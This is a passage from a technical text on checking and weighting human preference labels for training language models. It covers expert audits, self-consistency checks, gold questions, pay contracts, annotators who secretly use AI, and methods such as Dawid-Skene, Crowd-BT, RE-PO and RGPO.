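In a clean test of expertise, specialists and ordinary annotators would label the same pairs, and both sets of labels would be compared with independently established answers. In HelpSteer3-Preference, each pool labelled its own subject, so the pools can only be compared indirectly. Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on the different pools' labels and tested them on two benchmarks of response pairs with known answers.

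The model trained on the science pool's labels scored 78.4% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench. The model trained on the general pool's labels scored 77.1% and 69.7%, with almost four times as many pairs. The two pools labelled different prompts, so the science pool may have needed fewer pairs because its prompts were more useful for training a reward model, not because its annotators were specialists.

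On JudgeBench's coding questions, the reward model trained only on the code pool, which programmers labelled, scored 54.8%, lower than the 59.5% for the model trained on the general pool. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because their instructions asked programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench counts only correctness.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* provides more direct evidence. It found that crowd workers missed factual errors that experts caught in assertive responses. This supports using experts to judge factual accuracy, but it is little evidence on whether a subject expert, such as a chemist, is a better judge of tone.

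The industry has moved towards specialists. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) reports that Scale AI began with many contractors doing simple labelling and gradually added better-paid people with doctorates, nursing degrees and other advanced qualifications. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reposts a Guardian report on GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates AI answers for Google. Workers there said that pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", who needed a master's degree or a doctorate according to Slashdot's summary of a Wired report. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) describes much higher pay, but for writing realistic work tasks instead of comparing responses.

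The rule of thumb from the previous section values a label at (1 − 2p)² for an error rate of p, so it can be used to estimate how accurate annotators must be to justify these wages. Suppose generalists err on 25% of pairs, everyone works at the same speed, and new pairs are free. A super rater at $21 is then worth the extra money if their error rate is below about 21%. A specialist at $50 needs an error rate below 6%. If each pair costs as much as one generalist's label, the specialist's limit rises to about 14%.

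These limits assume random errors. When most generalists make the same mistake, collecting more of their labels won't correct it, but one person who knows the answer can. It therefore makes sense to send specialists the pairs that need their knowledge and leave the rest to cheaper annotators.

### Expert audits and self-consistency checks

Annotators with degrees can still skim. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator's care as η, the share of pairs the annotator judges carefully. The annotator chooses at random on the rest. The company can't observe η, so it has to estimate it from a sample of the annotator's work.

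In an expert audit, an expert labels some of the same pairs, and the company counts how often the two labels match. The expected rate is

agreement with the expert = ½ + c × η / 2

The alignment c describes how strongly careful annotators and the expert prefer the same response. For a single pair, it is 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful annotator picks response A and q is the chance that the expert does. This is 1 if both are certain to choose the same response, 0 if either is equally likely to choose A or B, and about 0.3 if both have a 77% chance of choosing A. The c in the formula is the average over all pairs.

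When c is 0.3, an annotator who is careful on every pair agrees with the expert 65% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs and clicks randomly on the rest agrees 62% of the time. The company has to detect the random clicking from that difference of three percentage points.

A self-consistency check needs no expert. The company shows the annotator some pairs twice and counts how often the two labels match:

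agreement with oneself = ½ + (1 − δ) × η / 2

The slip parameter δ accounts for careful annotators sometimes changing their answer the second time, which they do on a fraction δ/2 of pairs. If δ is 0.1, the fully careful annotator matches their earlier label 95% of the time, and the one who is careful on 80% of pairs matches it 86% of the time. This nine-point gap is three times as wide as the gap in the audit.

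Suppose the company wants at most a 5% chance of mistaking either of these two annotators for the other. A standard sample-size calculation gives the following numbers.

| Check | Agreement at 80% care | Agreement at full care | Checks needed per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit of random pairs (c = 0.3) | 62% | 65% | About 2,800 |
| Expert audit of clear pairs (c = 0.81) | 82% | 91% | About 190 |
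| Self-consistency check (δ = 0.1) | 86% | 95% | About 110 |

A clear pair here is one on which 95% of careful people, and the expert with the same probability, would choose the same response.

Better statistics can't fully fix random audits. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the errors of any test, even one that used the true preference probability of every pair. On three of four preference datasets, this limit fell to a reasonable level only after 100 to 500 audited pairs per annotator. It took far fewer on the fourth, Skywork's, where most pairs have a clear winner. If annotators label 1,000 pairs a week and the company assesses them weekly, experts would have to check a few hundred pairs from each person, so much work that the company could pay the experts to do the labelling instead.

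Self-consistency checks are more informative than audits when 1 − δ is greater than c, meaning that careful annotators agree with themselves more often than with the expert. This is likely if people differ because each has stable tastes, but less likely if each person wavers. In the extreme case, a careful annotator with a 77% chance of choosing A would choose independently each time they saw the pair. They would match themselves on only 65% of such pairs, exactly as often as they match the expert, so self-consistency checks would have no advantage. Wu's experiment, in which people justified choices they had never made, is a reason to expect some wavering. A company can estimate δ by having a few trusted annotators label the same pairs twice.

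The formula also assumes that an annotator who skims a pair the first time skims it the second time too. If attention lapses independently, the annotator has to be careful both times, so η becomes η². The annotator who is careful on 80% of pairs would then match themselves 79% of the time instead of 86%. Fewer than 50 repeats would be enough to flag them, but a company using the original formula would estimate that they were careful on only 64% of pairs.

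### Gold questions

Since audits need far fewer labels on clear pairs, a company can use only pairs whose answers are beyond reasonable doubt, called gold questions. An annotator who is careful 80% of the time gets 90% of them right, so they have less than a 5% chance of answering 29 in a row correctly. The company also pays only once to establish each answer, because it can reuse the question for every annotator.

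Catching people who click at random takes even fewer gold questions. Suppose a fifth of annotators do this and the others err on 18.75% of pairs. The overall error rate is then 25%, and each label is worth 0.25 of a flawless one. If passing a test of ten easy gold questions requires at least nine right answers, about 1% of the random clickers would pass, compared with 98% of annotators who answer such questions with 98% accuracy. If the company replaces those who fail, each label is worth 0.39. For annotators who label 1,000 pairs each, the test adds 1% to the labelling and raises the value of each label by more than half. Taking three votes per pair from the original pool would raise the value to 0.47, but would triple the labelling cost.

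The difficulty is finding enough suitable questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements: the answer must be certain, and the question must look like the rest of the work. If annotators can recognise gold questions, they can save their effort for those. The paper's method uses an existing reward model to estimate the probability P that the first response is better, then ranks pairs by

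certainty = 2 × |P − ½|

A score gap of three points gives P = 95% and a certainty of 0.91, while a gap of half a point gives P = 62% and a certainty of 0.24. The company takes the pairs with the highest certainty, and experts can check them before use. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and about a hundred questions, because annotators can exploit a smaller set.

They tested the ranking on six preference datasets. On most of them, the reward model agreed with the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. That agreement is high enough for a shortlist but too low for an answer key, because if 5% of the answers in a set of 60 were wrong, a perfect annotator would appear to make three mistakes.

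Liu, Cai and colleagues then recruited 90 workers through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each worker chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. For 45 workers, the gold questions were ordinary-looking pairs that the reward model had selected. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys. Workers who answered both gold questions correctly earned a bonus worth half their base payment. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could score the workers' accuracy.

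| Type of gold question | Accuracy of workers who passed | Accuracy of workers who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pairs with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

In both groups, workers who passed were more accurate on the remaining pairs than those who failed. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking questions are better at separating good annotators from bad ones, but the experiment is too small to establish this. Each group gave only 315 answers to the seven scored pairs. The accuracy gap between workers who passed and those who failed differed by four points between the groups, and the standard error of that difference is at least about five points, its value if half of each group had failed. The better argument for ordinary-looking questions is that annotators can't easily spot them.

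### Paying for careful work

A company can also use these checks to set pay. Under a bonus contract, annotators receive a base payment, plus an extra sum if enough of their checked labels match. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share that match. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare the two in a model where careful work takes effort, annotators choose how careful to be, and they dislike uncertain pay. They measure both contracts against what the company could achieve if it could observe η directly.

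With n checks per annotator, the shortfall from that benchmark shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus contract and 1/n under a linear one. Raising the number of checks from 100 to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to 44% of its original size under a bonus contract and 25% under a linear one. The paper also proves that no contract can make the shortfall shrink at a faster rate than 1/n.

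Bonuses do worse because annotators adjust their care to the threshold. If their care were fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially with the number of checks. Suppose the bonus requires matching labels on 90% of repeated pairs, and δ is 0.1. With 100 repeats, an annotator who is careful on 95% of pairs has an 11% chance of missing the bonus. With 1,000 repeats, the risk is below 0.1%. The annotator can then be careful on only 92% of pairs and still have about a 95% chance of earning the bonus. A more accurate test therefore lets annotators work closer to the threshold, so close cases keep arising.

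Linear pay has no threshold to exploit, but Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that, unlike a bonus threshold, it doesn't guarantee that annotators' care stays close to a chosen standard. More informative checks improve both contracts. With the values used above, one repeated pair gives the company about as much information as 18 random audits of an annotator who is careful 80% of the time.

These results describe how the shortfall changes as the number of checks grows. They don't show which contract is better for a given small number of checks, and the supporting comparisons are simulations. The experiment with 90 Prolific workers can't show this either, because all of them had a bonus contract.

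### Annotators who pass without being accurate

Self-consistency checks can miss annotators who make the same mistake both times they see a comparison. An annotator who believes that water boils at 100 °C everywhere could score 100%, and so could one who always picks the longer response and hardly reads either one. A linear contract based on those checks would pay both in full. Swapping the order of the responses on the second showing exposes annotators who always click on the same side, because they choose a different response each time, but it doesn't expose a preference for length.

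Gold questions may also miss a preference for longer responses if a reward model selected them. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on their English data picked the better of two concise responses 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the worse response was wordy. A model with this bias will assign its highest confidence to pairs in which the better response is also longer. The company can correct for this by including gold questions whose right answer is the shorter response.

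Memory also weakens self-consistency checks. If annotators remember their earlier choice on 30% of repeated pairs and repeat it, the expected match rates in the example rise from 86% to 90% and from 95% to 96.5%. The careless annotator looks more consistent, and the company needs about 160 repeats instead of 110 to tell the two apart. Leaving several days between the two showings and avoiding memorable prompts should help.

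Gold questions with obvious answers test little besides attention. Someone who knows no chemistry can reject a rude or dangerous response without being able to tell which of two chemistry answers is right. Selecting questions by certainty makes this worse, because it leaves out the pairs that are difficult for the reward model. To test skill, a company needs hard questions whose answers experts have established from evidence, such as the boiling-point question with its physics checked. These cost more to write, but each one can be used to test every annotator.

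Expert audits test annotators' knowledge on ordinary, difficult pairs. They are too expensive for rating individuals but can be affordable for rating the workforce as a whole. If an expert labels 400 pairs, four from each of 100 annotators, the average agreement rate will be accurate to within about five percentage points. That is accurate enough to reveal a subject on which most of the workforce is wrong, and the company can then send pairs on that subject to specialists.

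### Undisclosed AI use and sabotage

Some annotators pass the work to an AI model. Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) reported that many people doing labelling work through Amazon's Mechanical Turk had already begun doing this. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Two of them said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted to using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

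Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models on projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. The interviews show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught among thousands, and according to an internal document, some projects had more than ten thousand workers.

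According to Cox, one document told the people who review contractors' work not to use AI detectors because they are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. They are told to judge the overall pattern and not to tell contractors what made them suspicious, because that would help contractors hide their use of AI.

Most of these signs appear only in written work. If an annotator only clicks on one of two responses, only the timing can arouse suspicion, and the annotator can avoid that by waiting before clicking. HelpSteer3-Preference, which banned AI tools but allowed web searches, also required a short written reason for each choice. Reviewers can examine these reasons, though an AI model can write them too.

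The usual checks offer little protection against annotators who use AI to label. An AI model can label repeated pairs consistently, and it is likely to answer gold questions correctly if another model selected them for being easy. A bonus for passing these checks may encourage annotators to use AI. Comparing labels with an expert's would reveal AI use only if the AI's labels were worse than the annotator's own, and on factual questions they may be better.

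Accurate AI labels can still harm a company that believes they came from people. The company pays human wages for labels it could have bought far more cheaply, and the labels lack the independence that makes repeated labelling work. If three annotators copy their answers from the same AI model with a 15% error rate, their majority is wrong on 15% of pairs instead of the 6.1% expected from independent errors, and their perfect agreement makes the labels look excellent. Openly permitting AI help at least avoids the deception, because the company can record which labels the AI influenced.

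A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst response on purpose. Deliberate reversal does more damage than random clicking because each reversed label cancels a correct one. If 10% of otherwise flawless labels are random, the average label is worth 0.81 of a flawless one, but if 10% are reversed, it is worth 0.64. Self-consistency checks would miss someone who reliably picks the worse response. Gold questions would expose them quickly, unless they recognised those questions and answered them honestly.

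## Estimating each annotator's reliability and weighting the labels

Gold questions and repeated pairs require a company to buy extra labels just to test annotators. Ordinary labels also contain evidence about who is reliable, because accurate annotators agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones. A company can use this evidence to give more weight to labels from annotators who seem more reliable. The calculation takes little compute, but it needs either pairs that several annotators have labelled or a model that can predict their labels.

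### Scoring annotators without an answer key

Suppose Dana labels 90% of pairs correctly, and Emil and Farid each label 60% correctly. The company doesn't know these figures, but all three label the same pairs, so it can count how often they agree. If they err independently, Dana agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and Emil and Farid agree with each other on 52%.

Let c be the share of pairs on which two annotators agree minus the share on which they disagree. It is 0.16 for Dana and either of the others, and 0.04 for Emil and Farid. If each annotator has accuracy q, c is the product of the two annotators' values of 2q − 1. Dana's value is therefore

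2q − 1 = √(c(Dana, Emil) × c(Dana, Farid) / c(Emil, Farid)) = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8

which gives q = 90%. The same calculation recovers the other two accuracies, all without a single known answer.

The negative square root gives a second solution, in which Dana is right 10% of the time and the others 40%. This solution reverses every right answer but gives the same agreement rates, so the company has to rule it out by assuming that annotators are generally right more often than wrong.

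The number of shared pairs needed depends on how accurate the annotators are. If all three are 85% accurate, about 90 shared pairs are enough to estimate each one's accuracy with a standard error of five percentage points. Estimating Dana's accuracy that precisely would take nearly 10,000, because Emil and Farid are too close to chance to be much use for comparison.

### The Dawid-Skene procedure

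Real projects have many annotators who label different, partly overlapping sets of pairs. Dawid and Skene solved this problem for errors in patient records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Their procedure works as follows when applied to preference pairs.

1. Guess the right label for each pair, usually by majority vote.
2. Score each annotator by how often they match the guesses.
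3. Recalculate the probability that each response is better, giving more weight to annotators with higher scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the scores stop changing.

This is an example of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when some of its quantities are unobserved. After each round, the model fits the labels at least as well as before, but the procedure may stop at a local optimum rather than the best solution overall.

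Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. A label from an annotator with accuracy q multiplies the odds of the chosen response by q/(1 − q). Suppose Dana picks response A, Emil and Farid pick response B, and both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand. The odds in favour of A are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

so A is better with a probability of 80%. Dana outvotes the other two, and it would take six annotators like them to outvote her. Over all pairs, a simple majority of the three is right 79% of the time, while the weighted verdict is right 90% of the time. But the weighted verdict always follows Dana, so the other two labels never change it. Weighting improves the use of labels already bought, but for new pairs the company would do better to pay only Dana.

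Dawid and Skene's abstract describes EM as "slow but sure", and it is very slow in this example. With enough shared pairs, scoring the annotators against the majority vote initially gives Dana 82% and the others 76%, because the majority vote includes Emil and Farid's mistakes. When Dana disagrees with both, the first reweighting gives her only a 31% chance of being right. That chance passes 50% on the sixth reweighting and gets close to 80% only after hundreds more reweightings. If the company stopped after five, its labels would be identical to the majority vote. EM converges much sooner when annotators are more accurate.

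The full procedure replaces the single score with a confusion matrix, a table of how often an annotator gives each label for each right answer. An annotator who picks the first response too readily might be right on 95% of pairs where the first is better but only 65% of pairs where the second is. With a single score of 80%, each of their labels would count as 4 to 1 evidence for the response they chose. With the matrix, a vote for the first response counts as 2.7 to 1 evidence and a vote for the second as 13 to 1.

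When each pair has one label, weighting can't change any verdict, only how much each label counts in training. By the earlier rule of thumb, unweighted labels from a mixed pool are worth the square of the average of 2q − 1. With ideal weights, they are worth the average of (2q − 1)². In the earlier example where a fifth of annotators clicked at random, ideal weights would raise a label's value from 0.25 to 0.31, while replacing those annotators would raise it to 0.39. In a pool where half the annotators are 85% accurate and half are 75% accurate, weighting raises the value only from 0.36 to 0.37. Weighting is therefore worthwhile mainly when some annotators are close to useless.

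### Hard pairs and Bradley-Terry scores

Dawid-Skene treats all pairs with the same right answer as equally hard. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced a model called GLAD that also estimates difficulty. It gives the chance of a correct label as

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's expertise and β is higher for easier items. An expert with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β = 1 and 60% of the time when β = 0.2. A weaker annotator with α = 0.5 is right 62% and 52% of the time. A mistake on a hard pair therefore counts little against either of them. The drawback is that each pair adds another number to estimate, and two or three votes say little about how hard a pair is.

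Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. In their version, called Crowd-BT, an annotator with reliability q chooses A over B with probability

q × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

On the camping pair, where the score gap is 1.5, an annotator with q = 0.9 chooses A 75% of the time. If q is 0.5, the formula gives 50% whatever the scores are, so that annotator's labels don't affect the scores. If q is near zero, the model reverses the labels, so it can learn even from someone who misread the instructions and always picks the worse response.

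*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes other models, which give each annotator a precision γ that multiplies the score gap. Someone with γ = 0.3 picks the better response 61% of the time when the gap is 1.5 and 82% of the time when it is 5. In Crowd-BT, someone with q = 0.6 improves only from 56% to 60% over the same gaps. Precision suits careful people who can't make fine distinctions, while Crowd-BT suits people who sometimes click at random. Chen and colleagues object that a related model, which also represents quality as a level of noise, can't distinguish random labels from reversed ones.

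Crowd-BT has the same mirror-image problem as the calculation with Dana. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with q = 1 for every annotator and fitting the scores first, which works if most annotators are good. If many are not, a few gold questions can supply the starting values.

In principle, Crowd-BT needs less direct overlap, because annotators who compare the same response with different alternatives still provide evidence about one another's reliability. But when each response appears in only one pair, the scores have to come from a model that reads the text.

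### When each pair has only one label

Dawid-Skene can't score an annotator whose pairs nobody else has labelled. A trained model's predictions can replace the missing second label, as in the algorithm by Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) takes a weighted average of a classifier's predicted probabilities and the annotators' labels. The weights depend on how often each annotator agrees with others and how often the classifier matches the majority, so some items still need several labels. Each item's predictions come from a copy of the classifier that was not trained on that item, because a classifier can memorise a wrong label and then appear to confirm it.

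Goh and colleagues tested this on 10,000 small photographs labelled by 511 people, deliberately including the least accurate members of a larger pool. They used each method to rank the majority labels from most to least suspicious, then checked the top 100 against the known answers. With the weaker of their two classifiers, CROWDLAB's top 100 were wrong 17.8 times as often as randomly chosen labels. The figure was 15.9 for GLAD, 13.3 for Dawid-Skene and 6.3 for agreement among annotators.

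The classifier's predictions alone reached 19.2 at this cut-off, although CROWDLAB was better in the top 10 and top 300. Most of the advantage over Dawid-Skene therefore seems to come from the classifier. That is less encouraging for preference data, because recognising objects in photographs is much easier than predicting preferences. A model trained with DPO on HH-RLHF matched only about 68% of the dataset's test labels.

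Adding the classifier to Dawid-Skene as one more annotator lowered the figure from 13.3 to 8.6. Such a vote counts the same whether the classifier is 51% or 99% sure. For preference pairs, Bayes' rule can take this confidence into account. If a model gives the chosen response a probability m of being better, and the annotator's reliability is q, then

probability that the label is correct = m × q / (m × q + (1 − m) × (1 − q))

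Suppose a reward model gives response A an 82% chance of being better than response B, and the annotator picks B. Then m, the model's probability that the annotator's choice is better, is 0.18. The label has a 66% chance of being correct if the annotator's reliability is 90%, but only 25% if it is 60%.

### Building reliability into DPO

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply this formula during DPO training. For each label, they calculate the probability w that it is correct and minimise

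−[w × log σ(d) + (1 − w) × log σ(−d)]

where d is the score gap in favour of the chosen response. A label with w = 0.5 has no preferred direction, and one with w near zero trains the model towards the response that the annotator rejected. They then move the annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels and repeat. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, and not all one half, Cao and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this procedure converges to each annotator's true reliability.

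The RE-PO experiments used two small language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, trained on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. They were evaluated on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, correcting for length. RE-PO raised the win rate of DPO from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama. It also improved three variants of DPO on both models. In most cases it beat label smoothing, which trusts every label to the same fixed degree.

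The seven-point gain for Mistral requires an initial reliability of 0.9. With 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the win rate is between 30.9% and 31.4%, a gain of about two and a half to three points. These experiments also don't test the weighting of annotators, because the data doesn't record who supplied each label. RE-PO used a single reliability for the whole dataset, so labels differed in weight only because of the model's own predictions.

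A better test is MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences that identifies its 227 annotators. Cao and colleagues gave each annotator a separate reliability and again saw higher win rates than with ordinary DPO. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used the same dataset for a method called RGPO, which depends on overlapping labels. It runs Dawid-Skene with three possible answers (A is better, B is better, or a tie) and drops the pairs whose most probable answer is a tie. It then weights the remaining pairs by

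½ × (1 + tanh((1 − H) / λ))

Here λ is a constant, and H measures how divided the annotators are, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. H is 0 if they are unanimous and 1 if they are evenly split.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2. The untrained model scored about 30% in both papers.

| Source | Reliability estimated for | Preference data | Ordinary DPO | With reliability |
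|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | The whole dataset | UltraFeedback prompts | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | Each of 227 annotators | MultiPref | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Each of 227 annotators | MultiPref | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | Each of six label positions | HelpSteer2 | 28.8% | 31.8% |

RGPO improved on baselines that gave every annotator equal weight in 32 of 36 results, across two language models, two datasets, three training methods and three measures. The largest gains came where ordinary training had failed. When Llama was trained on the HelpSteer2 data with SimPO, a variant of DPO, RGPO raised its win rate on a set of difficult questions called Arena-Hard from 6.1% to 26.1%, still below the untrained model's 36.9%.

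Most of RGPO's benefit seems to come from choosing and removing pairs. On MultiPref with DPO, the full method achieved 38.3%, reliability estimation alone achieved 37.5%, and the final weights alone achieved 35.8%. Reliability estimation classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% when all annotators counted equally, so RGPO trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. Its weights vary little because the formula never gives one pair more than twice the weight of another. RGPO also understates differences between annotators. If Dana disagrees with Emil and Farid, and each counts in proportion to their reliability, her side gets 43% of the vote, although Bayes' rule gives her an 80% chance of being right.

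The two papers estimate the reliability of MultiPref's annotators very differently. Using RE-PO, Cao and colleagues estimate that most have reliabilities close to 1, while Huang and colleagues report an average score of 0.646 using RGPO. RGPO averages accuracy over three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 0.33, and it counts every departure from the inferred answer as an error. RE-PO starts from a high reliability and allows for honest variation under the Bradley-Terry model. The scores are useful for comparing annotators within one method, but a company shouldn't treat them as accuracy rates or use them to set pay.

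### One weight for each pair

The method of Luo and colleagues, RW-DPO, ignores annotators and estimates a separate weight w for each pair. With m again the model's probability that the chosen response is better, it gives the recorded label a probability of

w × m + (1 − w) × (1 − m)

A weight of 1 uses the label as given, ½ gives it no influence, and 0 reverses it. If each pair's weight were unconstrained, training could discount or reverse any label that contradicted the model's predictions. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty on −log w, which keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the contradiction is strong. The penalty stops growing once the weight is low enough, so a full reversal remains possible.

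RW-DPO starts with ordinary DPO training. It then measures how strongly the model contradicts each label, relative to the typical spread of score gaps, and lowers the label's weight if this measure exceeds 0.85. A label that scores 2 gets a weight of about 0.66 on the first pass. Training continues with the new weights, and the process repeats.

Luo and colleagues reversed a share of the labels on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The table gives win rates against a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels, so 50% means the two models are equally good. One baseline, rDPO, corrects the training loss using the true share of reversed labels. Another, PLC-DPO, estimates whether each pair is clean, reversed or tied.

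| Labels reversed | DPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

A higher win rate is weak evidence that a method has identified the incorrect labels. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO had equally high win rates on average, and neither got worse as errors increased, but this wasn't mainly because they found the reversed labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the correct labels. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly, so reversed labels received no more than their proportional share. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been reversed.

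RW-DPO identified errors much better in simulations where only clear-cut pairs had reversed labels, flagging 95% of the reversed labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. Real preference data has too many close pairs for errors to be identified this precisely. Luo and colleagues prove that finding every reversed label from one label per pair requires the gap between the two responses' scores to grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs, the gap must be roughly 10 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose the lower-scored response at that gap only about once in 20,000 comparisons.

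### Labels from ordinary users

Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. These labels are cheap, and users are often good judges of answers to their own questions, but some click without reading. Companies can't easily insert gold questions or repeat pairs, because users write the prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than careless users, who should choose it about half the time.

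If η is again the share of pairs that a person judges carefully, and μ is the share on which careful users prefer the stronger model, then

probability of choosing the stronger model = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Suppose μ is 0.98 and a user chooses the stronger model 80% of the time. Then η is 0.30/0.48, or about 0.63. With 50 labels from that user, the standard error is about 0.12. If the models are closer in quality and μ is 0.74, the same precision takes about 280 labels.

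We can't estimate both η, a user's attentiveness, and μ, the probability that an attentive user prefers the stronger model, from the choices alone. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or attentive on a fifth of pairs and choosing at random on the rest, with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate μ. An error in that estimate rescales everyone's attentiveness by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of users.

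Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. A reward model chose the label when a user was attentive, and a coin flip decided it otherwise. Cai and Li estimated each user's attentiveness with EM, kept the top 80% of users, and trained a language model with DPO on their labels. The table shows the model's win rate against the untrained model when the prompts came from UltraFeedback. In the last column, the filter used each user's true attentiveness instead of the estimate.

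| Share preferring the stronger model (μ) | All users | Estimated top 80% | True top 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models were identical, users' choices contained no information about their attentiveness, so the filter had no effect. Cai and Li warn that a very large quality gap between the models can also be a problem, because pairs with an extremely weak rejected answer can be less useful for DPO.

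The simulated users behave exactly as the formula assumes, so these results show that the estimates work when its assumptions hold, but real users may not meet them. The main risk is assuming that μ is the same for everyone. Suppose μ is 0.74 on average, but one careful user asks about topics on which the stronger model is better only 60% of the time. The formula would estimate that this user is careful on just 42% of pairs. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account.

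### Where the estimates fail

Annotators with few labels get unstable scores. Huang and colleagues traced the lowest reliabilities in MultiPref (below 0.4) mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs. A confusion matrix with three possible answers makes this worse because it requires six separate estimates per annotator. A company can steady the scores by starting each annotator with, say, eight imaginary correct labels and two wrong ones. Someone whose only three labels all look wrong then scores 62% instead of zero. The imaginary labels hardly affect the score of someone with 100 real ones. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) takes a more formal Bayesian approach to annotator quality in the Bradley-Terry model.

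HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in a pair's list of ratings in place of an annotator ID. If different people fill the same position on different pairs, that position's score describes a mixture of people and can't show which of them is careless.

Shared errors are more dangerous, because these methods treat agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose Dana is 90% accurate, and two other annotators secretly copy their answers from the same AI model, which is 85% accurate. The copyists always agree with each other, and Dana agrees with them on 78% of pairs. The formula from the start of this section then estimates the copyists' accuracy at 100% and Dana's at 78%, so weighting gives each copyist more influence than Dana, even though the copyists are less accurate.

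Missing knowledge can have the same effect. Suppose four annotators with scores of 80% believe that water boils at 100 °C on a mountain, and a fifth with a score of 90% knows that it boils at a lower temperature there. Dawid-Skene would give the false response a 97% chance of being right and lower the fifth annotator's score for disagreeing. Pairs with independently established answers can reveal this error.

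Methods that rely on a model's predictions can also reinforce the model's mistakes. Suppose a specialist labels only pairs on which the model gives the right response a 10% chance of being better. She chooses correctly every time, and her estimated reliability starts at 90%. RE-PO's full updates would lower that estimate to 50%, then 10%, then about 1%, even if the model didn't change. Training would then use nearly all her labels in reverse. Cao and colleagues didn't see this failure when they started from well-trained models, but they acknowledge that it could happen with a badly misaligned one. The guarantees for RW-DPO similarly require that the initial DPO model has learned roughly the right preferences. Gold questions give some protection if the company fixes their answers in advance and doesn't revise them using the model's predictions.

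Finally, these methods can mistake a minority taste for poor work. Suppose 70% of annotators consistently prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer short ones. On pairs that differ only in length, Dawid-Skene would estimate the larger group's accuracy at near 100% and the smaller group's at near zero, and would count the smaller group's votes as evidence for the detailed answers. In a more varied dataset, annotators with the minority taste would also lose weight on other kinds of pair. Suppose an annotator matches the right answer on 90% of factual pairs but the majority's taste on 10% of pairs about length. If a quarter of the pairs were about length, their estimated accuracy would be 70%, and their label on a factual question would count as evidence of 2.3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. To avoid this, a company can estimate reliability only from pairs with checkable answers and use the resulting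 weights only on similar pairs.

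## Reaching consensus with fewer extra votes

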